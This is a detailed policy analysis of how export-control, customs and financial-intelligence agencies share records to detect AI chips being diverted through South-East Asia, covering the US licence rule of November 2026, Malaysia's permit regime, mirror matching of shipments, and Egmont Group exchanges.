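A licence requirement also gives BIS more time to act on a tip or make a pre-licence check. Goods that need no licence can ship as soon as the exporter has filed its declaration. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, so requiring a licence for such goods gives it about two more months.

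The licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers dates from November 2023. It also covers companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied to these companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A front company could evade the requirement by hiding its Chinese owner. If the seller believed the buyer was Malaysian, nobody applied for a licence, so BIS had no file.

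Under the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the buyer is, as do re-exports to them and transfers within them. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

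The one large exclusion is for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, which do not need a licence in the five countries as long as the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports the transaction. A US cloud company can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia without waiting two months for each delivery, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still gets a record. BIS has put the reporting instructions on a separate web page and warns that they may change.

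The rule also covers data centres that rent out computing power. Suppliers now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with a parent in, China or another covered country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. The licence requirement can also arise after delivery, if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold.

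Data centres already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

If the rule had been in force in 2024, the sales to the South-East Asian buyer in the Super Micro case would probably have needed a licence. The servers went through Taiwan, which is not one of the five countries, but the rule covers re-exports from Taiwan to Thailand or Malaysia. BIS could then have compared the licence application with the buyer's power supply. The buyer could still have lied in the application, and the same people might have set up a company in a country outside the five. C4ADS has already found shipments that went through Vietnam and India.

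### Malaysia's permit and what each government can see

Malaysia has required a strategic trade permit for exports of US-origin AI chips since 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced the rule. The rule also covers chips that only pass through a Malaysian port or airport. Companies must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice when they know or suspect that the chips will be misused.

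US licences and exclusion reports show which chips should be going into Malaysia and who is buying them, while Malaysian permits show which chips may be exported. Neither government can work out from its own records how many chips should still be in the country. An official with both sets could estimate this by subtracting the permitted exports from the expected imports, and could also estimate which companies should have the remaining chips. Inspectors could then check whether the chips are there.

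| Record | Who receives it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| US licence application | BIS and the US agencies that review it | No foreign government automatically |
| Report on a sale to a US-headquartered buyer | BIS | No foreign government automatically |
| Result of a US end-use check | BIS | The public, but only if BIS puts the company on a published list |
| Malaysian permit for US AI chips | Malaysia's trade ministry | No US access that either government has announced |

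On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the new rules were hard to enforce because the country did not have good records of who buys chips there, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The government therefore asked the United States for the names of the companies that import the chips.

In October 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) had already urged the Commerce Department to share information with Malaysia "where appropriate" and help it find out who owns its new data-centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips that carry anti-diversion technology. Thirteen months later, Malaysia was still asking for company names.

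US law limits what BIS may disclose from a licence file, so BIS may not be able to share whole applications. A list of importers' names would reveal much less, but would be enough for Malaysian officials to start asking companies where their chips are.

Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. This gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate, but it could also make officials there reluctant to tell Washington about shipments they missed, because the admission might count against them.

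### The groups that already exchange information

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members tell each other when they refuse an export licence to a buyer outside the group, with the aim of stopping the buyer from getting the same goods from another member. They send summaries twice a year for most dual-use goods, and individual notices, normally within 30 to 60 days, for the more sensitive ones. A refusal does not bind the other members, but if one of them approves essentially the same sale of a sensitive item within three years, it should tell the rest.

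Exchanging these refusal notices does little to help trace diverted AI chips. The exchange covers only goods on a list that members agree by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. The United States adopted its AI-chip controls on its own, outside that list. Even if the chips were listed, a sale that needs no licence would produce no refusal to report, and a diverter who is refused can reapply under another company's name. A notice that arrives after 30 days would also come too late for a server that changes hands within a week.

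The Export Enforcement Five is smaller and more involved in daily casework. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States formed it in 2023 so that their enforcement agencies could share leads and coordinate investigations. The G7 countries have a similar working group, set up mainly to stop Russia from evading sanctions. Intelligence agencies have their own channels, but Chung says the ones among the five Export Enforcement countries remain "narrow and ad hoc" on AI.

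Few of the countries on the chip routes belong to any of these groups. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil, Taiwan and Vietnam are outside all three, though India joined Wassenaar in 2017. The members are mostly countries that make sensitive goods, and the groups work best when a buyer is looking for another supplier. But AI chips usually come from US companies, and the missing information is about what happens after the first sale.

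### Lessons from the Russia effort

The campaign to keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons is the largest recent test of this kind of cooperation. In July 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom listed 38 types of goods that Russia was trying hardest to get. By February 2024 the list had grown to 50 and become the Common High Priority List.

The list uses international customs codes, so an exporter in Germany, a bank in London and a customs officer in Turkey can all search for the same goods. Governments can publish it without revealing any investigation or company secret, which makes it easy to share with countries outside the alliance. The codes are less precise for AI chips. An AI server and an ordinary server can have the same six-digit code, so a similar list for AI chips would have to add model names or technical limits.

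BIS also shifted its checks towards countries through which goods might reach Russia. The number of checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus rose from 174 in fiscal year 2022 to 502 in fiscal year 2023. Nearly 20% of the 676 checks over the two years had an unfavourable or unverified result.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified | Share not favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 2 | 29 | 18% |
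| 2023 | 502 | 36 | 65 | 20% |

BIS cites the overall rate as evidence that its checks work. Specialists chose these companies because they looked suspicious, so the rate does not estimate how much trade was being diverted. But the rate stayed about the same while the number of checks nearly tripled, which suggests that BIS had not run out of suspicious companies to visit. More officers would probably have found more of them.

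The effect of the checks is harder to determine. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus in the two years, and only seven had closed by the time of the audit. A case generally takes four to five years. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how far its checks improve compliance. BIS also reported closer coordination with its allies and more than 815 additions to the Entity List, but the auditors did not verify those statements. None of these figures measure how many components these efforts kept from Russia, and Western parts continued to reach it through third countries.

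The shared list is probably the useful part of the Russia experience for chips, since countries can use it without joining a group or giving others access to their files. Choosing the members of a group is harder. Chung wants a standing arrangement for sharing intelligence on AI that would include the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. All four make chips or the machines that produce them, so their help matters if the goal is to slow China's own chip industry. Of the four, only Taiwan is on the alleged Super Micro route, and the proposal leaves out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

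Trade agreements may cover some of the missing countries. BIS says that in 2025 it worked with US trade negotiators on agreements that require several partners to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. Its annual report does not name the countries or mention any deadline for answering a request.

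## How customs services exchange shipment data

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty in force since 2017, lets one member's customs service ask another about a declaration it doubts and sets a 90-day deadline for the answer. Most customs cooperation is older and rests on agreements between pairs of countries. Customs officers also record seizures and suspects in shared databases, and some groups of countries send each other declaration data automatically.

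Customs data is useful for tracing chips because a border crossing normally leaves two records, an export declaration filed with one government and an import declaration filed with another. Different companies usually file them. A smuggler who describes the shipment differently in the two declarations creates a mismatch, but only someone who sees both can notice it.

### Answering a single request

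Under a customs mutual assistance agreement, customs services give each other information to enforce customs law. These agreements tend to be similar because governments start from a template. The body now called the World Customs Organization (WCO) adopted a model in 1967, and the United States has negotiated from it since joining in 1970, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Customs Mutual Assistance Agreements (CMAA)*. The WCO says its members still use its model agreement extensively.

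Governments keep signing new customs agreements. The Netherlands and New Zealand signed theirs on 10 March 2022, and Canada and the United Kingdom signed theirs eight days later. The preamble of Tractatenblad's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and New Zealand* (2022) mentions "prohibitions, restrictions and measures of control" as well as customs duties, so these agreements cover more than unpaid tax.

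Under the WCO model, one customs service can ask another whether goods that left the first country lawfully entered the second, and under which customs procedure. An investigator tracing a server needs nearly the same information. For example, Singapore could ask Malaysia whether thirty servers arrived, and whether the importer cleared them for domestic use or put them in bonded storage.

Many agreements also provide for spontaneous disclosure, in which one authority sends another information without being asked. A typical clause, which Law Insider reproduces from five contracts, covers goods known to be involved in a customs offence, vehicles that smugglers may use and new smuggling methods. But the parties have to share this information only "if they consider that to be necessary", so a customs service that finds a suspicious shipment and doesn't report it to the other party has probably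 not broken the agreement.

Countries without a bilateral agreement can use the WTO procedure set out in *Measure 12*. It has the advantage of including Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO but not the WCO.

Suppose Singapore's customs service doubts that the thirty servers really went to the Malaysian reseller named on the export declaration. It must first check the declaration and its other papers. Then it writes to Malaysian customs, stating the reason for its doubt, the companies' names if it knows them, and which documents it wants. Malaysia should reply with the details in the matching import declaration. If Singapore asks, Malaysia should also send the invoice, packing list, certificate of origin and bill of lading, and confirm that they are true copies. The list doesn't mention the air waybill, the air cargo equivalent of a bill of lading, although AI servers usually travel by air.

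Malaysia doesn't have to verify the papers it sends Singapore, open an inquiry, translate anything or ask the importer for more documents. Singapore therefore learns only what the importer chose to tell Malaysian customs. If the importer told both governments the same lie, Malaysia's reply will appear to confirm it.

Malaysia can also postpone or refuse the request if answering would interfere with an investigation, if its own law forbids disclosure, or if that law requires the company's consent and the company refuses. It does not have to provide information that would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. That exception could cover many sales records, because resellers don't want competitors to know who their customers are.

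The 90 days are a target that applies only "to the extent possible", not a measure of how long countries actually take. Even an answer within 90 days could arrive too late, because the alleged rush of Super Micro servers to China in 2025 lasted only a few weeks.

The procedure also limits what Singapore can do with Malaysia's answer. Its customs service may share the information only with the customs authorities handling the matter, and only for the purpose stated in the request, unless Malaysia agrees otherwise in writing. Malaysia can also require a promise that the information will not be used as evidence in a criminal case without its written permission. That condition would affect the Singapore police, who have been investigating false declarations. The limit on sharing would also affect the United States, where customs would need permission to pass a WTO reply to BIS because BIS is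 not a customs service.

Bilateral agreements can allow more than the WTO text, which expressly permits such agreements. The European Union has gone furthest. Under Regulation 515/97, which governs customs cooperation among its members, a German court can use a document that French customs obtained for German customs as if German officers had obtained it themselves. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia have no comparable rule among them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection says that courts at home and abroad recognise its agreements as a legal basis for cooperation, but a prosecutor still has to check what the relevant agreement allows and whether the document meets the court's rules.

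### Shared enforcement databases

A request for information works only if the customs officer already knows which country to ask. Databases help officers first find out that another country has seen a similar case.

The WCO's Customs Enforcement Network is a worldwide collection of seizure reports. A customs service enters what it seized, where, on what route and how the sender hid it. The reports leave out the names of people and companies, which makes countries more willing to contribute but makes it harder to follow a particular smuggler. If Malaysia entered its October 2026 seizure, an analyst in Hong Kong could learn that someone had sent servers described as electronic components through Kuala Lumpur airport, but couldn't search for other shipments by the same forwarding company. A separate part of the network lets officers exchange secure messages during joint operations, so they can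 share names when authorized.

In the EU's Customs Information System, an officer in one member state can enter a company, person, vehicle or type of goods and ask officers elsewhere to report a sighting, watch discreetly or carry out a specific check. For a chip shipment, an officer could enter the name of a suspect reseller and ask customs officers at every EU airport to open its next consignment. The request would reach them while the goods were still in transit.

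The EU also has an index of customs investigation files. An investigator can search it for a company's name to learn whether another member state is investigating the company, or has done so, and which office to contact. The index doesn't show what is in the file.

In February 2025, Singapore's investigators could have searched a similar index for Megaspeed and learned that a US inquiry existed and whom to call in Washington, provided the Americans had listed their file. But the US Commerce Department was leading the inquiry at the time, so an index open only to customs services would not have included it.

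An entry in one of these databases is mostly intelligence, which an officer can act on by opening a crate or calling a colleague. A prosecutor who wants the seizure report or the file behind the entry must request it through a channel that permits its use in court.

### Sending declarations automatically

With automatic exchange, the exporting country sends data on every shipment of an agreed kind, and the importing country can compare the data with what arrives. This avoids the main weakness of requests and watch lists, which is that someone has to suspect a company first.

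Short flights leave customs services little time to compare records before a shipment lands. US exporters can file a declaration for air cargo as little as two hours before the scheduled departure, and a flight from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur takes about an hour. If Singapore applied the same limit, Malaysia could have only about three hours between the filing and the landing. A computer could compare the records in that time, but officials could not do it by exchanging letters.

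The WCO has promoted this kind of exchange through Globally Networked Customs, which is meant to give countries standard legal and technical components so that each pair doesn't have to design its own connection. The two governments still have to agree on which data to send and what the other side may do with it. The preamble to the *International Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Customs Matters*, a WCO text, describes information exchange as essential to risk management and calls for "clear legal provisions" to govern it.

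Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have linked their national trade portals. They first used the link to exchange certificates of origin, which importers need to claim lower duties. A few members began exchanging a customs declaration document at the end of 2020, and others joined later. The document gives the importing country data from the export declaration. This could help Malaysia check servers coming from Singapore, since the data would come from Singapore's side of the sale.

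The ASEAN exchange would help less with the rest of the route, because the United States, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China are outside ASEAN. A server that flies from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur and then to Hong Kong crosses two borders, and the exchange covers neither.

The EU collects some shipment data centrally. Shipping lines must report the movements of containers bound for the EU, and the European Commission gives national investigators access to these reports and to data from customs declarations. An investigator can see that a container stopped at a port the importer didn't mention. The reports cover only sea freight, so an equivalent for AI servers would need data from airlines and freight forwarders.

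Automatically exchanged data is well suited to choosing which shipments to inspect. If an inspection leads to a prosecution, investigators will normally ask for a certified copy of the declaration, because the exchanged data doesn't show who signed it.

| Form of exchange | What the other country gets | When | Main condition | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Declaration details and copies of supporting papers | After someone has become suspicious; the WTO target is 90 days | The request must give a reason and a purpose | Depends on the agreement; a WTO reply may need written permission |
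| Shared database | Seizure reports, names to watch for, or the existence of a file | After an officer enters the record | Access rules; the WCO's seizure reports leave out names | Mainly a lead; the file behind it needs a separate request |
| Automatic transfer | Data on all shipments of an agreed kind | Possibly before arrival | Both countries must agree on the data and its use | Mainly for risk checks; a court will usually want a certified copy |

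### Matching an export with an import

Mirror matching means pairing the export record of a shipment with the import record in the next country. The easiest way to pair them is by air waybill number, if both records include it. Otherwise an analyst has to match them by date, weight, quantity, value and names.

Suppose each of the thirty servers from the earlier example weighs 170 kilograms when packed. They fly from Singapore to Malaysia in March. Five days after they arrive, a Malaysian forwarder sends a consignment to Hong Kong. The records might look like this.

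| Field | Singapore export | Malaysian import | Later Malaysian export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March | 4 March | 9 March |
| Description | Servers | Servers | Electronic components |
| Quantity | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gross weight | 5,100 kg | 5,100 kg | 5,080 kg |
| Value | $12.0 million | $12.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Sender | Singapore distributor | Singapore distributor | Malaysian forwarder |
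| Receiver | Malaysian reseller | Malaysian reseller | Hong Kong trading company |

The Singapore export and the Malaysian import match. The import value is slightly higher because importers usually include international freight and insurance, while exporters leave them out.

The later export looks like the same cargo under another description. The quantity is identical and the weight has barely changed, but the sender and receiver are new and the declared value has fallen by 95%. The servers were declared at about $2,350 a kilogram on arrival, and the "components" are declared at about $118. These details give an officer good reason to open the crates before the flight leaves, though they don't prove that the same servers are inside.

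Weight is probably the hardest field to fake, because airlines weigh cargo to set charges and balance the aircraft. A smuggler can write any value on an invoice, but an airline would likely notice if thirty servers were declared at 500 kilograms. A careful smuggler might remove the accelerator boards from the servers and ship them separately. The weight would then no longer match, and an analyst would have to compare the number of chips or their serial numbers.

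An export from Singapore may have no matching import record in Malaysia because the flight was delayed or the importer used a different tariff code. The servers may also be in bonded storage, with no import declaration yet, or they may have been transferred to another flight and sent somewhere else. The quickest way to find out is to ask the carrier where it delivered the goods listed on the waybill. A missing match is most useful if someone investigates it within a day or two, while the explanation is still easy to check.

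An analyst can also compare one company's import and export totals. If the reseller imported thirty servers and exported twenty, ten should still be in Malaysia, either with the reseller or with a Malaysian customer. Malaysia could use such totals in its review of whether imported chips have been re-exported. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, report that the review also covers chips only routed through the country.

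Foreign data could fill gaps in that review. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reported that Taiwan recorded exports of $3.6 billion worth of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. March alone accounted for almost $2 billion. Malaysia could compare those figures with its own import records to estimate how much arrived without a clear declaration, but it would need the individual Taiwanese records to identify which companies to visit.

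Mirror matching can miss diversion that happens after a truthfully declared delivery. If a buyer declares that servers are going to Malaysia and they arrive there, the export and import records for that leg will match, even if the buyer secretly plans to send the servers on. The Super Micro route may have looked like this, since prosecutors allege that the servers were repacked for China after delivery to the supposed end user. Matching could still catch the next crossing if the countries of departure and arrival were willing to share their records. For a shipment to China, that would require help from Chinese or Hong Kong customs, which have no obvious reason to enforce US export controls. The best available comparison may therefore be between what entered the last transit state and what left it.

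### Codes, free zones and false descriptions

Tariff codes make it harder to match shipment records. Most customs services use the WCO's Harmonized System, which gives each type of goods a six-digit number. Code 8471.50 covers processing units for computers, which can include both an ordinary office server and a server with eight AI accelerators. A loose accelerator card may go under 8471.80, for other computer units, or 8473.30, for parts, so two honest companies can give the same card different codes.

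Countries add their own digits after the first six of a Harmonized System code. ASEAN members share an eight-digit system, but the United States and China have their own extensions, so a detailed US code won't match a detailed Chinese one. The World Customs Organization revises the shared codes only about every five years, which is slower than chip models change, and the next edition takes effect in January 2028.

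Malaysia's permit rule uses technical limits, including total processing performance. Its form for assessing a shipment has fields for the chip model, manufacturer, onward destination and end user, according to Popular AI. Those fields would be much better for matching than a tariff code. But a smuggler who calls the cargo "components" won't fill in the form, so the officer at the airport will see only the false description.

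Free-trade zones, where goods can be stored or moved on without going through the normal import process, create a different problem. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes the zone at Kuala Lumpur airport as a place for goods passing through the country. The servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 were in this zone, due to be re-exported.

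If goods never formally enter a country, there may be no import declaration to match. A foreign customs service that asks for one could be told that no record exists, even if the goods spent a week in an airport warehouse. The WTO request procedure makes this worse because it covers import and export declarations and doesn't require the other country to investigate.

Companies can also change a shipment's paperwork in free zones. IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network* lists re-invoicing, relabelling and document changes as services that logistics hubs can provide, and names Malaysia's Port Klang Free Zone as one possible location. That report concerns customs duties, and many of the services are lawful. For example, a trader may issue a new invoice because it has sold the goods. But each new invoice can change the value, buyer and description,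 which are most of the fields an analyst would use to match the shipment's records.

Smugglers of simpler goods use the same methods. In 2024, Malaysian customs found 196 kilograms of edible bird's nests in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur airport. The importers had declared them as cargo in transit to other countries and named a shipping agent as the receiver on the flight documents, according to Bernama, the Malaysian state news agency. Someone searching the records for the real buyer would have found the agent. The same method, used with servers, would hide the next owner from both customs services.

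Malaysia's permit rule also applies in free zones, according to Popular AI. This closes the legal part of this gap for AI chips, but officers still have to find the servers.

A declaration filed two hours before departure leaves little time for a person to check it, and an automatic check may clear the cargo before a correction is filed. Automatic matching would have to run again whenever a record changed, with closer scrutiny of changes made after the goods had left.

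### Fifty shipments found in public data

Private researchers have tried mirror matching with the trade data they can get. In a September 2026 study, C4ADS traced fifty shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China by combining South-East Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. The registers can help show who owns the firms at either end of a shipment, which customs records usually don't.

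In an earlier investigation with the New York Times in 2024, C4ADS found trade data indicating that a Vietnamese company was importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also appeared as the sender of similar server hardware. Either record alone might have been routine, but together they suggested that the company was passing servers on.

Open-source investigators at All Eyes on Wagner found six shipments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes how a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam, sent consignments of 8 and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. The investigators linked Etron Vietnam to a Chinese group through a website address. Some of the six shipments may also be among C4ADS's fifty, so the two totals shouldn't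 be added together.

The fifty C4ADS shipments were small, averaging about $268,000 each, less than the value of one of the servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026. That seizure was worth about nine-tenths as much as all fifty shipments over three years.

In the same study, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the fifty shipments would contain roughly 440 chips, while the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is 290,000 H100-equivalents. The units differ and prices vary by model, but if Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, C4ADS found at most a tiny fraction of the trade.

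C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it could find a shipment declared as "Nvidia A100" but not one declared as "computer components". Its sample therefore probably contains careless senders, people who didn't know about the rules, and people in places where they had little to fear from naming the chip. The sample is weak evidence of how the largest smugglers work.

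Public data also can't prove a shipment was illegal. A customs record doesn't show whether the sender had a US licence, and a box of chips could be going back for repair. BIS could check the licences, and customs services could check the invoices. C4ADS's list would be a good starting point for them, especially since it includes routes through Vietnam and India, where the November 2026 licence rule does not apply to every buyer.

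More detailed data would help, but CNAS argues that existing US law makes it difficult to collect. Its 2025 paper includes draft wording for a rule requiring companies to notify the government about AI chips. With those notices, a government could search customs records for chips it knows were sold, instead of searching millions of records for the few that list the model.

### What led Malaysia to the servers in October 2026

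The best-documented customs success against AI chip diversion is Malaysia's seizure of thirty servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. Officers inspected a warehouse in the airport's free zone on 15 October. The servers had arrived from another Asian country under a single air waybill and were due to leave for a third country.

Customs said the AI chips seized at a Malaysian airport were worth 49.5 million ringgit, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). By the time customs announced the seizure on 28 October, officers had called in a Malaysian company that helped arrange the shipment, but they had made no arrests.

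Malaysian customs believes that the same network was behind five cases in 2026, involving goods worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. After the October seizure, the largest was probably the seizure of 72 servers on 5 June. Officers had detained one suspect by the time they announced that case three weeks later, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). The June and October seizures were together worth 102.4 million ringgit, so the other three cases were small unless the real total is well above 100 million.

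The June servers were worth about $180,000 each, even with duties and taxes included, and the October servers about $400,000 each, so they were probably different models or had different numbers of chips. An officer looking for the next shipment therefore couldn't rely on a single price, but both senders had used the airport's free zone and described the servers as some kind of components.

There is no public evidence that a foreign government prompted the October seizure. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said officers found the servers during an inspection but didn't say why they chose that warehouse. The accounts from the Associated Press, Reuters and Bernama mention no tip from the United States or anyone else. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* also attributes the June discovery to an inspection.

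Malaysian officers could have identified the warehouse or the forwarding company themselves, which is a simpler explanation than a foreign tip. By October, they had already dealt with several shipments that they linked to the same network, had detained a suspect in June and knew how at least one cargo had been described. A foreign tip is still possible, since customs services often keep their sources secret, particularly while a case is open.

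If so, Malaysia found the servers through its own records and inspections, and the seizure isn't an example of successful international data exchange.

Foreign records would be more useful for the next stage of the investigation. The country that sent the servers should have an export declaration showing who shipped them and how that company described them. If the company declared servers but the description Malaysia received was "electronic components", someone changed it on the way, and investigators would know which part of the journey to examine. If the export declaration also said "components", the false description began with the sender or its forwarder. The customs service in the intended destination could search for earlier imports by the same buyer, though it might not want to help. Malaysian customs hasn't said whether it has asked either country for these records.

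## How financial intelligence units exchange leads

A smuggler who changes the description of a server on a customs form still leaves a record of the payment for it. Banks must report transactions that they suspect involve the proceeds of crime. These reports go to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a national office that analyses them and passes the results to police, customs or other agencies. FIUs also exchange information with each other, mostly through the Egmont Group, an association that 13 of them formed in Brussels in 1995. It had 182 members by July 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025*.

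The group covers more of the chip routes than the customs arrangements do. The FIUs of the United States, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Hong Kong all belong to it. Mainland China's FIU was not a member in 2025, so investigators may lose a payment trail in mainland China even if every other FIU helps.

### From a bank's report to a foreign answer

Suppose the Malaysian reseller in the earlier example has a dollar account in Singapore. A Hong Kong trading company pays $12.6 million into it. Two days later the reseller pays the Singapore distributor $12 million for thirty servers. Dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States, so a bank in New York may see both transfers. The bank might find it odd that a company with little earlier business received the money for the servers from a third party just before buying them.

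The New York bank doesn't need proof of a crime to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that serves as the American FIU. It must file within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it is not allowed to tell the companies involved.

Someone at FinCEN then has to notice the report. Egmont members received 22.6 million reports of suspicious transactions in 2024 and sent each other 22,625 requests for information, or about one request for every thousand reports.

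If a FinCEN analyst asks Singapore about the payments, the request goes through the Egmont Secure Web, a protected messaging system that the members own jointly. The analyst names the companies and the account, explains the suspicion and asks who owns the reseller, where its money came from and what happened to the remaining $600,000.

Singapore's FIU, the Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office (STRO), first checks what offence the request concerns and whether Singapore's law allows it to help. It then searches its own database and may ask the bank for records. The reply might show that the Hong Kong company had also funded two other server buyers, which FinCEN could not have learned from the New York bank.

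The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and evaluates countries against them, measured STRO's response times in *MER Singapore 2026* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2024.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The US bank files its report | Up to 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |
| FinCEN picks out the report and writes to Singapore | No fixed limit |
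| Singapore answers | Within 7 days for urgent requests, under its procedures; within 60 days for over 98% of the others |
| Singapore agrees to let other agencies see the answer | No fixed limit, though it should decide promptly |

An ordinary lead could therefore take 90 days plus however long it waits at FinCEN. The alleged rush of Super Micro servers to China took a few weeks. When leads move that slowly, FIUs are more likely to help officials refuse the buyer's next order than stop the first one, unless the bank reports at once and FinCEN marks its request urgent.

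Some ordinary requests move faster. In November 2023 a North American FIU asked STRO, Singapore's FIU, about a person suspected of moving fraud proceeds into an investment account there. STRO made inquiries, including with the financial institution, and replied within three weeks. With the foreign FIU's consent, it also shared the information with the Singapore police, who seized S$1 million.

### What an FIU may do with the answer

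Under the Egmont Group's 2013 principles for exchanging information, FIUs should help each other both on request and spontaneously. This help is reciprocal, so each FIU gives the kind of assistance it would expect to receive. An FIU should also be able to question banks for a foreign partner, using the powers it has for its own cases. STRO, Singapore's FIU, obtained records from banks and other reporting businesses for about 23% of the requests it received.

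Many FIUs can exchange information without a treaty, but some need a written agreement first. Members signed 47 such agreements in connection with their July 2025 meeting in Luxembourg.

An FIU may use the information it receives only for the purpose of its request, and it needs the sender's prior consent to use it for anything else or pass it to another agency. In the example, FinCEN would need STRO's permission to give the reply to BIS, and probably further permission before BIS sent it to Malaysian customs. FinCEN could save time by asking for both permissions in its first message. STRO could also send the information directly to Malaysia's FIU instead of waiting for Washington to forward it.

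A financial intelligence unit that shares information should normally agree to its wider use. It can refuse if that use would fall outside its anti-money-laundering law, could harm an investigation, would do clearly disproportionate damage to someone's legitimate interests, or would conflict with basic principles of national law. Even with consent, the information usually remains intelligence rather than evidence, and a prosecutor who wants bank records for court normally has to request them formally.

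Egmont members sent 106,736 spontaneous disclosures in 2024, nearly five times the number of requests, although the count includes disclosures to foreign agencies other than FIUs. Singapore sent 834 from 2020 to 2024, mainly to the United States, Britain and Australia. So Singapore and Washington already had a working channel for unrequested tips when they separately investigated Megaspeed. Neither government has said publicly whether it used that channel in the case.

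The Egmont Group is revising the 2013 principles. The revision covers how quickly FIUs should answer requests and how they should cooperate when one wants another to suspend a transaction.

### Matching names through FIU.net

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) that has a suspect's name often doesn't know which country to ask. Sending the name to every partner would create work for all of them and reveal whom the FIU is investigating. The European Union's FIUs can narrow the search through a network called FIU.net.

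FIU.net lets FIUs compare lists of names in pseudonymised form. Each FIU's computer turns the names in its files into codes, and another FIU can check whether the code for its own suspect appears among them. The check returns only "hit" or "no hit". After a hit, the two FIUs exchange an ordinary request and reply.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Each letter has a number, from 1 for A to 26 for Z, and a name's total is the sum of its letters. The Dutch FIU has files on Anna Weber (83) and Paul Klein (101) and shares only the two totals. The Swedish FIU then searches for three people.

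| Swedish search | Code | Result | What the Dutch file contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Weber | 83 | Hit | Anna Weber, possibly the same person |
| Lars Lund | 101 | Hit | Paul Klein, a false match |
| Eva Klein | 79 | No hit | Nothing on her |

Lars Lund and Paul Klein are unconnected, but the letters in their names happen to add up to the same number. The Swedish FIU would discover this when it sent a follow-up request, but the request would reveal its interest in Lund to the Dutch. A real system uses much better codes and can add details such as a date of birth, which makes chance matches rarer. A few chance matches may be worth accepting, since they make it harder to work out from the codes alone who is in another country's files.

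The method can also miss people. If the Dutch also had a file on Lars Lund under the spelling "Lundh", its code would be 109. The Swedish search would miss that file and still return the false match with Paul Klein. Chinese names are a particular problem because banks in different countries may write the same name differently or reverse its order. A system can allow for common variants, but it will then return more false matches.

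No EU country lies on the main alleged chip routes, so FIU.net would help mainly when a European bank, reseller or company director is involved. The Egmont Group is developing a matching system for its Secure Web, which could allow similar searches between Singapore, Malaysia and the United States. This kind of search could also work on hardware records.

The EU is also giving the job of hosting and developing FIU.net to its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which opened in Frankfurt in 2025. AMLA can organise joint analyses, in which several FIUs work on one cross-border case, and an FIU that declines must explain why. Banks will still send their reports to the national FIUs.

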